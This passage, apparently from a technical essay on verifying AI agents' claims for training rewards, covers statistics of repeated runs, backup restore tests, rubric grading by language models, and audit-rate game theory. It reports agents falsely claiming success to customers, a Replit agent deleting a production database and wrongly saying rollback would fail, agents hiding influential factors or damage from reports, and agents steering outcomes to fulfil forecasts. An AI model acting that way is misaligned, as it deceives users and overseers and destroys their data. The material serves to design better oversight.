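The maintenance agent also claims to know why the timeouts happened. Checking this means running the service with and without the new pool setting while keeping everything else the same. For example, applying the new setting requires a restart, which could itself clear the timeouts for a while, so the runs without the new setting need a restart too.

If a bug appears every time, two runs are enough to check a fix. The run without the change should fail, and the run with it should succeed. SWE-bench builds this comparison into its tasks. Each task has some tests that fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix, and others that pass both before and after, to catch any damage the fix might do.

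Intermittent bugs take far more runs. Suppose a bug appears in a fraction *p* of runs. If a change does nothing, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an unfixed bug to have a 95% chance of showing itself, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1, the answer is 28.4, which means 29 runs. The number grows quickly as the bug gets rarer:

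| Share of runs in which the bug appears | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

For rare bugs, the number of clean runs needed is about three divided by the failure rate. If the timeouts appear in only 10% of hour-long load tests, the clean runs alone take 29 hours of machine time. If they appear every time, the two runs take two hours. Running 29 copies of the service at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the machine time.

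An agent that doesn't do this arithmetic can easily make an honest mistake. If it makes a useless change and then runs the service three times, it will see no timeouts 73% of the time and will probably report a fix, with three real, successful runs in its log.

The probability that the bug is gone after 29 clean runs also depends on how plausible the fix was to begin with, so it is not necessarily 95%. It is about 96% if the change had an even chance of working, but only about 70% if the change was a guess with a 10% chance. A partial fix can also pass. If the change reduces the failure rate from 10% to 5%, there is still a 23% chance of 29 clean runs.

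These figures assume that somebody already knows the failure rate, perhaps from months of monitoring. Otherwise, runs without the change are needed to measure it. In 29 such runs, the timeout would occur about three times. Suppose the 29 runs with the change then had no timeouts. This would be fairly weak evidence that the change worked, because if it made no difference, three failures scattered at random over all 58 runs would still all fall in the unchanged group about 12% of the time. With 50 runs of each kind, and five failures against none, that chance falls below 3%. Checking a change that took the agent a minute then takes 100 hours of machine time.

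Comparing runs tests only part of the claim. If a larger connection pool stops the timeouts, the pool size matters, but the underlying fault may be a slow query that holds connections too long. The larger pool would then hide the problem until traffic grows. To support the diagnosis, an engineer would have to check what the connections were being used for when requests timed out.

For training, a developer can plant a bug in the order service and have a checker compare the agent's explanation with that known cause. The developer then runs the load tests only once, to confirm that the planted bug causes the timeouts, rather than for every rollout.

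### Restoring a backup

A backup is useful only if somebody can turn it back into a working database. Testing this means setting up a spare machine, copying the backup onto it, starting the database, comparing its contents with what should be there, and deleting everything afterwards.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells this as an automatic service. According to AWS's *Restore testing*, the customer sets a schedule and chooses whether to test the latest backup or a random one from a given period. The service restores the backup, records how long that took, and deletes the restored copy. Comparing the contents is optional, and customers have to write the comparison themselves. They can keep the restored copy for 1 to 168 hours while the comparison runs. Without one, the test shows only that the restore finished, so a backup of an empty database could pass.

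AWS charges $1.50 for each backup it tests. Restoring data costs nothing extra for disk snapshots and $0.02 per gigabyte for AWS's shared file storage. The customer also pays for the restored copy while it exists. A test of a 500 GB database might go as follows, with data copied at one gigabit per second and rough assumptions for the other times.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Set up a machine and a disk | 5 minutes |
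| Copy 500 GB | 67 minutes |
| Start the database and let it recover | 10 minutes |
| Compare tables, row counts and the newest records | 30 minutes |
| Delete everything | 5 minutes |
| Total | About 2 hours |

If the machine and disk cost $1 an hour, the test costs about $3.50 from a disk snapshot and $13.50 from shared file storage. Having an engineer review the results for fifteen minutes would add $15 at the earlier rate of $60 an hour. That is more than the restore costs in either case, so automating the comparison saves more than finding cheaper storage.

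Looking up a "backup completed" log entry takes a few milliseconds, roughly a millionth of the time a restore test takes. But the entry shows only that the backup program finished without reporting an error. The program may have copied the wrong database, or nobody may have the key to decrypt the backup. AWS lists missing access to encryption keys as a common reason restore tests fail.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what can happen when nobody tests backups. An engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, meant to clear a broken secondary copy of the database but ran the command on the main one, and removed about 300 GB before stopping it. When the team looked for the daily backups, the storage folder was empty. The backup program was made for an older version of the database and kept stopping with an error. It emailed warnings, but the mail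 server rejected them. GitLab had never made anyone responsible for testing the backups.

GitLab recovered because an engineer had happened to copy the database to a test system about six hours earlier. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the test system's slow disks moved only about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, the 500 GB in the example would take 18.5 hours instead of 67 minutes. GitLab permanently lost the changes made in those six hours, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

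A check that takes much less work than a restore test would have caught the main failure, although people often cite cases like this to argue for restore tests. A program that listed the storage folder every morning and looked for a recent file of a plausible size would have found the folder empty. A restore test would also have revealed that recovery took 18 hours and that the test system's copy lacked some settings that connect projects to other services. GitLab now uses both kinds of check. It raises an alert if a backup of any of its databases is missing, and it validates the backups of its code repositories by restoring recent snapshots of randomly chosen disks.

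Agents can also be too pessimistic. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a user's production database and then claimed that rolling back the deletion would not work. The user recovered the data manually anyway (Fortune, 2025). The agent may have invented the claim or not known about the recovery options. Only an attempt at recovery could show that the claim was false, and a user who believed the agent would have had no reason to try.

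A two-hour restore for each of 10,000 rollouts would take 20,000 machine-hours, but a training environment can use a smaller database. At the same speed, one gigabyte copies in eight seconds, and a missing key or an empty file stops the restore at any size. Some failures depend on size, such as a disk filling up or a copy running past its time limit, so a developer would still need a few full-sized tests.

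## Claims that need judgement, search or waiting

A restore test may take hours, but it produces an answer. No single run can settle the maintenance agent's last three claims: that no other service uses the old column, that the new code is easy to maintain, and that load will fall next week.

### How a model grades with a rubric

The usual way to check a judgement is to split it into smaller questions using a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. For the claim about maintainability, the criteria might include "each new function does one job" and "a comment explains the new pool setting". A language model receives the task, the agent's work and one criterion, and outputs yes or no with a short reason. A program then combines the results into a score.

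In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers and wrote a rubric for each paper that arranges the criteria as a tree. They split each requirement until an expert could judge it in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 criteria. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors.

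Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as graders on 2,458 criteria, each applied to either a research report or the full log of a coding agent. Two groups of people independently labelled every criterion, and the researchers resolved disagreements between the groups. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that a grader correctly marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it correctly marks as unmet, so guessing gives 50%.

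| | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Best model | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |

Balanced accuracy is 1 − (*a* + *f*)/2, where *a* and *f* are the error rates. A score of 89.4% therefore means that *a* + *f* is about 0.21, so a reward based on these verdicts would be 0.79 higher on average for a met criterion than for an unmet one. The best models did about as well as a single group of annotators. The comparison slightly favors the annotators, because any mistake that both groups made became the official answer.

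Peng and colleagues left out criteria that depend on personal preference, so they would have left out "the code is easy to maintain". They measured how well models answer the small questions, but not whether good answers to those questions together mean that the code is easy to maintain.

The graders' two common mistakes were accepting work that met only part of a criterion and adding a requirement that the criterion did not contain. In one example, a user asked an assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant refused but mentioned a confidential rule. The criterion was about keeping the rule confidential, but the grader passed the assistant because it had protected the key. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 more often overlooked missing steps.

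At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading an average coding log costs about 5 cents, so reading it once for each of ten criteria costs about 50 cents per report, not counting the grader's own reasoning. Putting all ten criteria into one request would cut the reading cost back to 5 cents. But with four or five criteria per request, all six models that Peng and colleagues tried this way became less accurate on coding logs, often by ten points or more. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps, though most of the gain comes from the first three to five votes. Five votes on each criterion would raise the reading cost to about $2.50 per report.

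Short texts cost much less to grade. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive language models grade essays, chat replies and similar texts, at a cost of 37 cents to $4.10 per 1,000 verdicts. Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without an explanation, cost just over one cent per 1,000 verdicts and was often about as accurate.

Running the cheap grader first and sending its doubtful cases to a better one saved money, but added at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy over the best single grader, because the graders made the same mistakes. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, that figure would be about 50%.

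Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of their three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%, but that is still three to four times the overlap of around 5% expected by chance for models that are right about nine times in ten. Most of Rao and Callison-Burch's criteria also asked for a rating on a scale, and the language models usually rated lower than people did. If all the graders are too harsh, their errors will agree. A second grader is therefore probably more useful for precise yes-or-no criteria than for ratings.

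### When a grader trusts confident language

A grader that reads only the conversation can mistake a confident claim of success for actual success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents on a benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one. In 616 of 1,730 failed attempts, the agent told the customer it had done something, such as issuing a refund, when it had not. Five models then judged whether attempts had succeeded. None had an AUC above 0.64 for telling false reports of success from true ones, where 0.5 is chance. Giving three of the models the full task specification did not help much.

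The graders did worse than guessing when they compared agents that falsely reported success with agents that admitted failure. Both kinds had failed, but in 70% to 82% of pairs the grader rated the honest agent as more likely to have failed. A reward based on these ratings would train agents to hide their failures. Removing the agent's closing message from what the grader saw helped a little, raising the best grader's AUC from 0.58 to 0.64.

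A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did better. It reached an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks and took about a millisecond per attempt, compared with four seconds for a model. If people reviewed the 10% of attempts it scored as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best model. With the classifier, half of the attempts they reviewed would be false alarms.

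The classifier would make a poor reward because its verdicts depend on wording. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, 20% to 25% of the verdicts changed, for both the classifier and the models. An agent could learn phrases that earn the reward without doing the work. A database query would settle these claims directly, so the study is mostly a warning against using a model to judge claims that a lookup can settle.

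The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer graders given more specific questions have done better. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 steps from agents' logs, using a separate rubric for each task. Its scores agreed with the average of three experts' scores at a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yang and colleagues' detector, which compares single claims with the records, also did well.

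But newer graders can be far too harsh. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models gave 56 student projects marks out of 100. On average, GPT-6 Sol's marks were 48 points lower than the teaching assistants' marks, and Claude Opus 5.5's were 41 points lower. Opus 5.5's marks still had the highest correlation with the assistants', at 0.74. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were only 6 points too low on average, but their correlation was 0.46. Opus 5.5 would therefore be the better choice for ranking several attempts at one task, but its marks are too low to decide which attempts reach a pass mark of 60.

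### What people cost

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how long professionals take to review work in their own field, using tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages, while doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361. Reviewing 10,000 rollouts at that rate would cost $860,000.

Review also uses up most of the time a model saves. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than an expert. But the researchers calculated that if an expert reviewed each result and redid the task whenever the model's version was worse, the process would be only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. With the older GPT-4o, whose work needed redoing more often, the process would be slower than having the expert do everything.

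Other studies give figures for checking by both people and models. Starace and colleagues estimate both figures for grading an attempt to reproduce a paper. In *FactReview* (2026), graduate students reviewed research papers with and without an automated reviewer. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate for scoring conversations with voice agents. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) covers the cost of writing rubrics.

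| Work | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Grading one attempt to reproduce a paper | Tens of hours | $66 |
| Reviewing one research paper | 96 minutes | $3.20, or $14.40 including experiments |
| Scoring one five-minute voice session | About 21 minutes for three raters | A few cents |
| Writing one rubric for a clinical case | 18 minutes, $29.50 | $0.02 |

The cheaper verdicts do not always match those of experts. The $66 grader had an F1 of 0.83 against expert labels, and switching to a model that cost $830 per attempt raised this only to 0.84. Those models are from early 2025, so the prices and accuracy are out of date.

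People and models can also share the work. With the automated reviewer's help, the students in *FactReview* took 25 minutes per paper instead of 96 and found 9.4 known problems instead of 5.6. This fits the earlier argument that confirming a flaw takes much less work than finding one.

For code, researchers mostly have records of reviews, which do not show how long reviewers spent reading. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Studies comparing pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents and humans conflict. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) finds slightly more discussion and a longer median wait for those from agents, while *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that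 agents' pull requests spend less time in review and attract fewer comments.

According to *3100 Opinions*, projects merged an average of 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's without human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.6% of the agents' pull requests that had a review were reviewed only by other agents. A developer who treated a merge as a sign of good code would therefore often reward work that no person had judged.

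### How often experts disagree

Paid experts may still disagree. People nearly always agree on the narrow pass-or-fail criteria in *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks. Agreement is lower when Patwardhan and colleagues ask people which of two pieces of work is better. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics and then scored the same answers, and fewer than half of the pairs of scores were close.

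| Question | Two people agree | A person and a model agree |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work meet this precise criterion? | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Does this report or coding log meet this criterion? | 90.4% | – |
| Which piece of work is better? | 71% | 66% |
| Are two scores within ten percentage points? | 46.7% | 40% |

In *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional questions, the kappa for agreement between two experts was 0.59, and between the best models and the experts it was about 0.60. A model that agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other may be as unreliable as they are.

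Suppose one of two pieces of work really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *r*. Two experts then agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². For this to equal 71%, *r* must be about 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, at a cost of $258 for *GDPval*. But if experts disagree because they value different things, adding more experts will only show which view is more common.

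The same limit applies to "the new code is easy to maintain". Asking three engineers can establish only that, say, two of them would be happy to work on it. To get a verdict that most reviewers would share, the agent has to make a more precise claim, such as that no new function is longer than 50 lines. Finer scoring scales can reduce agreement. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), removing the "partly met" option raised agreement between people and models by about 20 points, although some of that gain is automatic because fewer options leave less room to disagree.

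### Why absence is hard to confirm

Finding one query in another service that uses the old column refutes the claim that no other service uses it, but confirming the claim takes time in proportion to the number of places such a query could be. If the company has 200 services and each takes five minutes to search properly, the check takes almost 17 hours. A text search for the column's name is faster, but it misses queries that request every column and programs that assemble the name while running.

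A claim that a research idea is new has the same form, and checking it means searching all published work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that only 38% reported any method of checking novelty. The figure is approximate because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty than about simpler matters, such as whether the code was public.

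Checking a random sample takes less work, and the formula for intermittent bugs applies again. If a fraction *p* of the company's files use the column, the probability of finding no uses in *n* random files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*. So if *n* random files contain no uses, the fraction of files that use the column is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

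If 300 random files contain no use of the column, fewer than about 1% of all files use it. Among 20,000 files, that could still be 200. If only one file uses the column, a sample of 300 has a 1.5% chance of including it. The rule limits how common exceptions can be, but the agent claimed there were none. One forgotten query can break a service when the company deletes the column.

The rule also fails when exceptions cluster. Suppose the checker picks ten services at random, reads all 100 files in each and finds no use of the column. A service that uses the column probably does so in several files, while most services never use it, so the checker has effectively sampled ten services. The result shows only that fewer than about 30% of services use the column. Applying the rule to the 1,000 files would wrongly put the rate below 0.3%.

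Clusters in time cause the same problem. If an annual tax report reads a database column every January, a log from June will not show it, however many queries the log contains. If the June log held ten million queries and none read the column, the rule would still put the rate below 3 in 10 million.

The faulty eigenvalue program that Sun and colleagues found is a real example. The agent had tested it on 500 random matrices of each size without a failure, which puts the failure rate for such matrices below about 0.6%. But the program fails on certain two-by-two matrices with both enormous and small entries, because rounding wipes out a small difference that the calculation relies on. The random matrices had entries of similar size, so testing thousands more would probably not have helped. A test that deliberately mixed large and small entries exposed the fault.

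For the old column, a targeted search would start with reporting jobs, old scripts and anything that runs once a year. If the checker guesses well, this finds exceptions more efficiently than random sampling. But a targeted search that finds none doesn't give a failure rate for the rest of the code, as a random sample would.

### Claiming only what the agent searched

An agent can make its claim much easier to check by narrowing it. Instead of "no other service uses the old column", it could write "I searched these 14 code repositories for the column's name and found no matches". The log can settle that claim. A program confirms four things:

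1. The search command ran and finished without an error.
2. It searched for the right name.
3. It covered all 14 repositories, with no excluded folders.
4. It returned no matches.

This takes milliseconds, and running the search again takes perhaps a minute. The company still doesn't know whether other services use the column, but it can now see what remains unchecked. Someone can compare the 14 repositories with the company's list of services and find that three are missing, and someone who knows the code can point out that one service builds its queries at runtime. A reader of the original claim would have had to reconstruct the search to notice either gap.

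Narrowing a claim causes a problem in training. If the reward depends only on whether the claim is true, an agent can search one folder, report this truthfully and receive full reward. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, the agents that admitted leaving files out also missed the most defects. The reward therefore also has to depend on how much the agent searched, for example the share of the company's repositories it covered. A program can measure that share from the same log.

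Later summaries also need to keep the narrow wording. If another agent shortens "no matches in 14 repositories" to "the column is unused", it restates the broad claim without any new evidence.

### Predictions and late verdicts

Once next week is over, a program can compare the load forecast with the stored figures within milliseconds, but training needs a reward now. If training updates the model once an hour, the result of that check arrives at least 168 updates after the forecast. The developer could store the rollout and reward it after the check, but by then the model may have stopped making forecasts of that kind.

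Until then, a checker should not have to guess. Sun and colleagues let a check return "unavailable", which stops the system from marking the claim as fully verified but does not count as evidence against the claim. For training, a developer has three ways to get a more useful verdict.

The first is to shorten the forecast. The agent predicts load for the next ten minutes, and the environment keeps running until that time has passed. This delays each reward by ten minutes and ties up a machine. It also trains a somewhat different skill, because load over ten minutes depends mostly on current traffic, while load over a week depends on things like holidays and sales.

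The developer can also use past outcomes, by giving the agent the data as it stood on some past date, asking for a forecast and comparing it with what happened next. The environment must not contain later data, and the model must not remember the outcome from its earlier training. The developer also needs many different weeks. If the agent forecasts the same week in all 10,000 rollouts and load fell that week, every forecast of a fall gets the reward, including guesses. A simulator can supply unlimited weeks, but the agent then learns to predict the simulator rather than the real system.

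Past changes could also help check the claim about maintainability. The developer could take a later feature request from the project's history, have several agents add the feature to both the old and the new code, and compare how often they succeed. This would replace an opinion about the code with a measurement, although code that is easy for agents to change may not be easy for people to change.

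The remaining option is to score the forecast later, which works best if the agent states a probability. "Load will fall" could refer to any drop, however small, and gives no sense of how sure the agent is. "There is a 70% chance that average load will be at least 5% lower next week" is precise enough to score. One common method is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

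penalty = (*p* − *y*)²

If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

If an agent states a probability *p* and the true chance is *q*, the derivative of its expected penalty with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*. If the true chance is 70%, an agent that says 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, while one that claims certainty has an expected penalty of 0.30. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. A simple reward for being right lacks this property, because the agent would earn it 70% of the time whether or not it mentioned any doubt.

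Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, propose a way to train on such forecasts before their outcomes are known. The agent attaches a probability to each claim. A second model estimates how likely the claim is to be true, and the agent gets an immediate reward for giving a probability close to that estimate. The claim then stays in a queue until its outcome is known, when the developer uses the outcome to score the agent and update the second model. If the second model's estimates have drifted too far from the outcomes, the immediate reward counts for less.

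In a training experiment where the outputs were programs, a fixed reward model's scores kept rising while the true reward, measured by running the programs, fell by 90%. When the researchers kept updating the reward model with a 10% stream of real outcomes, the true reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed model. If both runs started at the same level, the true reward still fell by about 40%. The researchers also report that the warning signal for drift failed its first test.

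The experiment supports updating a reward model with real outcomes, but programs give their results immediately, so it does not show how well this works when the outcomes are a week late. The proposed measure of drift, the average distance between the estimate and the outcome, also needs adjusting for forecasts, because even a perfectly accurate estimate of 50% is always off by 0.5.

An agent that can affect an outcome can game its forecast of that outcome, although Reddy and Karmakar argue that an agent can only predict reality and cannot game it. The maintenance agent could make its forecast of lower load come true by leaving a fault that turns customers away. A developer who rewards forecasts should choose outcomes the agent cannot influence, such as traffic to a service it has no access to.

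## How often to check when a false claim carries a penalty

Developers can't practically run a four-hour load test or get an expert's review for each of 10,000 rollouts. Checking a random few (an audit) may suffice if an agent caught making a false claim is penalized heavily enough. Economists and game theorists have studied this idea since the 1960s, mostly for taxes, insurance and arms control.

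### The audit rate at which lying stops paying

Suppose the maintenance agent knows that two tests fail. It can admit this, or it can claim that all tests pass. Compared with admitting the failure, the agent gains *g* if the false claim goes undetected and loses *f* if an audit exposes it. (Here *f* is this loss, not a false-pass rate.) If the developer audits with probability *p* and audits never make mistakes, the average gain from lying is

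(1 − *p*)*g* − *pf*

Lying stops paying when this is zero or less, which means *g* ≤ *p*(*g* + *f*), or

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *f*)

If the loss equals the gain (*f* = *g*), the developer has to audit half of the claims. If the loss is nine times the gain (*f* = 9*g*), auditing 10% is enough. At Patwardhan and colleagues' price for expert review, auditing 10% of 10,000 rollouts instead of all of them cuts the bill from $860,000 to $86,000.

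At exactly this rate the agent does equally well by lying or being honest, so it is safer to check slightly more often. In *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), a model of regulators and firms, lying must do worse than honesty by at least a margin *δ*, which raises the required rate to (*g* + *δ*)/(*g* + *f*). With *f* = 9*g* and *δ* = *g*, the rate is 20%, and the agent still does worse by lying if the developer has underestimated the gain by less than *g*. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents and includes the work of preparing each kind of report, so the required rate rises further if lying also saves the agent work.

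Many training rewards have no penalty for false claims. If a pass earns 1, and both an honest admission of failure and a detected lie earn 0, then *f* = 0 and the required audit rate is *g*/*g*, or 100%. If the developer audits only 90% of claims, lying still gains the agent 0.1*g* on average.

The developer can create a loss by giving detected lies a negative reward or by rewarding honest admissions. If the reward for an admission is 0.2, then *g* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, so the required rate falls to 80%. If the reward for a detected lie is also set to −1, the required rate falls to 40%. However, if the reward for admitting failure is too high, the agent may stop attempting difficult tasks.

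### Audits that miss false claims

If an audit misses a fraction *m* of the false claims it examines, the chance of catching a lie is only *p*(1 − *m*), and the condition becomes

*p* ≥ *g* / ((1 − *m*)(*g* + *f*))

The table applies this to the detection rates of some checkers from earlier sections.

| Share of false claims the audit finds | Required rate if *f* = *g* | Required rate if *f* = 9*g* |
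|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 87% (Yang and colleagues' detector) | 57.5% | 11.5% |
| 68% (Qwen2.5-72B on a weak model's mistakes) | 73.5% | 14.7% |
| 51% (Autorubric) | 98.0% | 19.6% |
| 17% (Qwen2.5-72B on a stronger model's mistakes) | Impossible | 58.8% |

An audit rate that works at the start of training can therefore be far too low once the agent is stronger. If *m* is greater than *f*/(*g* + *f*), the agent gains on average by lying even when the developer audits every claim. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives this limit for arms control, where an inspector wants to deter a state from breaking a treaty.

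### Tickets, debts and taxes

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and somebody who may gain by breaking a rule. Avenhaus's simplest example is ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare, or pays the fine if an inspector comes. Fare dodging stops saving money on average when the inspection rate reaches the fare divided by the fine, which is again *g*/(*g* + *f*). With an invented fare of €3 and fine of €60, that rate is 5%.

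Munich's inspection rate roughly fitted this formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and avoided them. Similarly, an agent that can tell which rollouts the developer will audit can lie in all the others.

If everybody is honest, inspections find nothing, and the inspector is tempted to stop. Passengers who expect this will start dodging fares again. Game theorists solve this by having the inspector announce an inspection rate and commit to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. A developer can commit by programming the rate into the training environment, but has to resist lowering it when audits stop finding lies.

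Economists have studied this problem in contracts. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers a firm whose profits an investor can learn only by paying for an audit. If the investor must decide by a fixed rule when to audit, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits only when the firm reports that it cannot pay.

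Townsend then shows that random audits can do better. When the investor audits every report of low profits, a firm with high profits strictly prefers to tell the truth. The investor can therefore save some of the cost by auditing slightly less often, without making a lie worthwhile.

### Why penalties cannot grow without limit

Under the formula, a large enough penalty makes nearly all auditing unnecessary. With a penalty of 999*g*, the required audit rate is 0.1%. Townsend notes that if there is no limit on how bad the punishment can be, the investor can bring the audit rate as close to zero as they like. In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) trace this idea to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, and rule it out by assuming that nobody can pay more than they own.

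A reward in training is only a number, so no such limit applies, but false alarms still limit how large the penalty can usefully be. Suppose a claim earns *g* if it is accepted, −*f* if an audit rejects it, and nothing if the agent leaves it out. If the developer audits a fraction *p* of claims, and audits reject a fraction *a* of the true ones they check, a true claim earns *g* − *pa*(*g* + *f*) on average. When the developer checks every claim and *a* is 10%, any penalty above 9*g* makes this average negative, and the agent does better by leaving true claims out.

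In principle, the developer can avoid this by lowering the audit rate as the penalty rises, because the average loss from false alarms depends on the product *p*(*g* + *f*). But lowering the rate helps only if the false alarms are random. Maxwell's log checker, for example, repeatedly flagged honest admissions of failure. If an audit always rejects one kind of true claim, any audit rate that deters lies will also deter that kind of claim.

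Agents are also often unsure whether a claim is true. If an agent thinks a claim has probability *c* of being true, and audits are perfect, the claim is worth making when

(1 − *c*) · *p*(*g* + *f*) < *g*

At the minimum audit rate, *g*/(*g* + *f*), the agent still makes any claim that has some chance of being true, so this rate deters only claims the agent knows to be false. At twice that rate, the agent drops claims it considers less than 50% likely to be true. At ten times the rate, it drops anything below 90%. If *f* = 9*g*, ten times the minimum rate means checking every claim. The agent would then leave a useful suspicion about the cause of the timeouts out of its report, unless it could state the suspicion as a probability.

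Avenhaus lets the inspector choose how strict an inspection is. A stricter test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, which harm both sides. The best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the inspected party no longer gains by cheating.

Rewards can replace part of the penalty. In Border and Sobel's best schemes, honest taxpayers get money back when they are audited, so they prefer to be audited. If an honest report earns a bonus *b* when an audit confirms it, the required rate falls to *g*/(*g* + *f* + *b*). With no penalty, a bonus equal to *g* lowers the rate to 50%. Border and Sobel had to limit rewards too, because a huge prize with a tiny probability raises the same problem as a huge fine.

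### When the report decides what gets audited

Audits are more effective when they target the reports a liar would make. In Border and Sobel's model, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and the tax office never audits the highest report, because nobody gains by overstating their wealth. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) also combines random selection with targeting by report. A developer could likewise audit "all tests pass" more often than "two tests still fail".

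Choosing which claims to audit based on what the model reports backfires if the lie is an omission. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a question and then rate from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. To audit a rating, a program changes that part of the input three times and records the fraction of times the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and this fraction, as in the Brier score.

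With only three trials, the measured share is noisy. If a factor truly changes the answer half the time, even an honest rating of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.083. If the chance of an audit is proportional to the rating, the model can avoid this penalty by rating the factor 0, because the program then never checks it. If every factor has the same fixed chance of an audit, a low rating doesn't make an audit less likely, so the honest rating is best.

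The researchers calculated the most profitable ratings for a simulated reporter, using 4,000 sets of measurements from real models:

| Audit rule | Factors rated truthfully | Factors hidden | Factors exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the rating | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Proportional, with a bonus for each audited factor rated above zero | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of the rating | 100% | 0% | 0% |

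The 36.9% is a share of all factors, and it apparently includes every factor that had any influence, since the other 63.1% had no influence to hide. The bonus was meant to discourage hiding, but it led the reporter to exaggerate the irrelevant factors instead.

A mixed rule kept most of the targeting by assigning 10% of the audits independently of the ratings and the rest in proportion to them. This brought the share of truthful ratings to about 98% without increasing the total number of audits. Two other scoring formulas gave the same result.

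The 10% figure will not suit every setting. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the smallest independent share at which honesty beats hiding everything, and the result depends on the noise. With five factors, two of which change the answer half the time, the share must be more than 45% with three trials per audit, but only about 8% with 30. That 10% worked in their data suggests that most factors there changed the answer either nearly always or nearly never. Their proof compares honesty only with hiding everything, so they rely on the simulation to rule out partial distortions.

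They then tested five commercial language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model read the audit rule and chose from a menu of possible ratings. When the menu showed the expected reward for each option, the models almost always hid everything under proportional audits and told the truth under independent ones. Their instructions were to pick the highest number shown, so this mainly shows that they could follow instructions. When the models had to work out the best option from the audit rule alone, they chose the truth much less often under independent audits, and their choices depended much less on the rule. In repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, proportional audits led to more hiding, most clearly in the two strongest models.

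Models can also leave out something that influenced their answer when nobody has given them a reason to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read about a man and a woman who had answered math questions in a job interview, and said the man was the one who was good at math. Changing the genders changed its answer, but it had rated gender as having no influence. A proportional audit would never have checked that rating.

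An agent's report has the same weakness if the developer audits only the claims it contains. A maintenance agent that has damaged a second configuration file can leave the damage out of its report. Some audits should therefore start from the task's requirements or a list of all the changes, rather than from the report.

### What a limited budget can and cannot prevent

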